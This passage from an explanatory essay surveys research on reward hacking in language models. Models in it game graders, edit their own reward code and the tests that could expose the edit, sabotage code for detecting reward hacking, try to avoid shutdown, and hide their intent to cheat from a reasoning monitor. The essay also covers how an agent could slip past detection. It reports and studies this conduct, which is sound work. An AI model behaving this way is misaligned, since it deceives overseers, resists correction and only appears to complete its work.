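| Disempowering people to keep reward | A model disables the people who could lower its score | The model also satisfies step 4 and is able to act on it |

Anthropic carried out an early test of how far such behavior spreads. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. In early tasks it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in later ones by altering a checklist to make it look as if it had finished its work. They then gave it a task it had not been trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It did so in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials, and in a few of these it also changed the tests that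 might have revealed the edit. A model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never edited its reward code in 100,000 trials.

The experiment shows that a model can go from flattery to reward tampering without being trained to tamper. Turner drew the opposite lesson, because the model almost always left the reward code alone even though it could easily have exploited it. The results are consistent with both readings. A tampering rate below 0.2% in a 2024 model is weak evidence about what a more capable model would do, and the researchers had designed the training to encourage cheating.

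Later models exploited graders without such encouragement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 did so in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research engineering tasks. The rate was below 1% on a larger set of software tasks. METR pointed out that the model could see the scoring code in the first set but usually not in the second. In one task, which asked for a faster program, o3 searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned that answer. When METR asked o3 whether such behavior matched what the user wanted, the model said no.

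The model's answer rules out simple misunderstanding but does not show that the model values reward. Turner later listed other reasons why a model might mention reward in its written reasoning. It may use the word loosely to mean doing well, imitate texts about AIs that seek reward, or pursue a high score as a means to something else. He thinks nearly all the cheating observed so far consists of finding unintended ways to complete a task, a behavior his 2022 essay did not address.

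*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Mia Taylor and colleagues collected over a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as a poem written to satisfy a crude scoring rule, and trained several models to imitate them. The models went on to cheat in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. When asked to write a reward function for themselves, they tended to write one that gave the maximum reward. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also began to give answers unrelated to scores, including fantasies about ruling as a dictator, and tried to avoid being shut down.

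Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) used real training tasks. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with rewards on tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in quite different tests. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of cases. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but the other bad behavior fell by 75% to 90%.

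The last result is hard to explain if the harm came from a growing desire for reward, because the model earned its rewards by the same tricks under either instruction. It fits better if the model had learned to associate cheating with a certain kind of character. This gives some support to Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever thoughts accompany an action. It offers little reassurance about safety, because the model didn't need reward as a motive to sabotage people's work.

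In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

None of the experiments from 2024 and 2025 tested whether a model would disempower people to keep its reward. The attempts to avoid shutdown in Taylor's study come closest, but nothing linked them to protecting a reward.

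Turner has become less confident since 2022. He had assumed that a network would form its values before it had any concept of reward, but language models learn the concept from text before their training with rewards begins, so that training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He also worries that models may seek reward because they were trained on text that describes intelligent AIs as doing so. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He would accept that he was wrong if a model chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, without instructions to maximize reward, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. One could repeat the test on a model trained without any text about AI to find out whether such text or the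 training with rewards was responsible.

Cohen's essay describes another way to detect an agent that plans to control its reward. If its operators never give it a reward above 0.9 but its model of the world predicts rewards of 1, the agent presumably expects to interfere with the signal, and the operators can shut it down. Cohen warns against training the agent to avoid triggering this test, because it would then plan to give itself as much reward as it could without being detected. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI report something similar in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They penalized a model for thinking about cheating in its written reasoning, and under strong pressure of this kind it went on cheating but stopped writing down its intention to do so.
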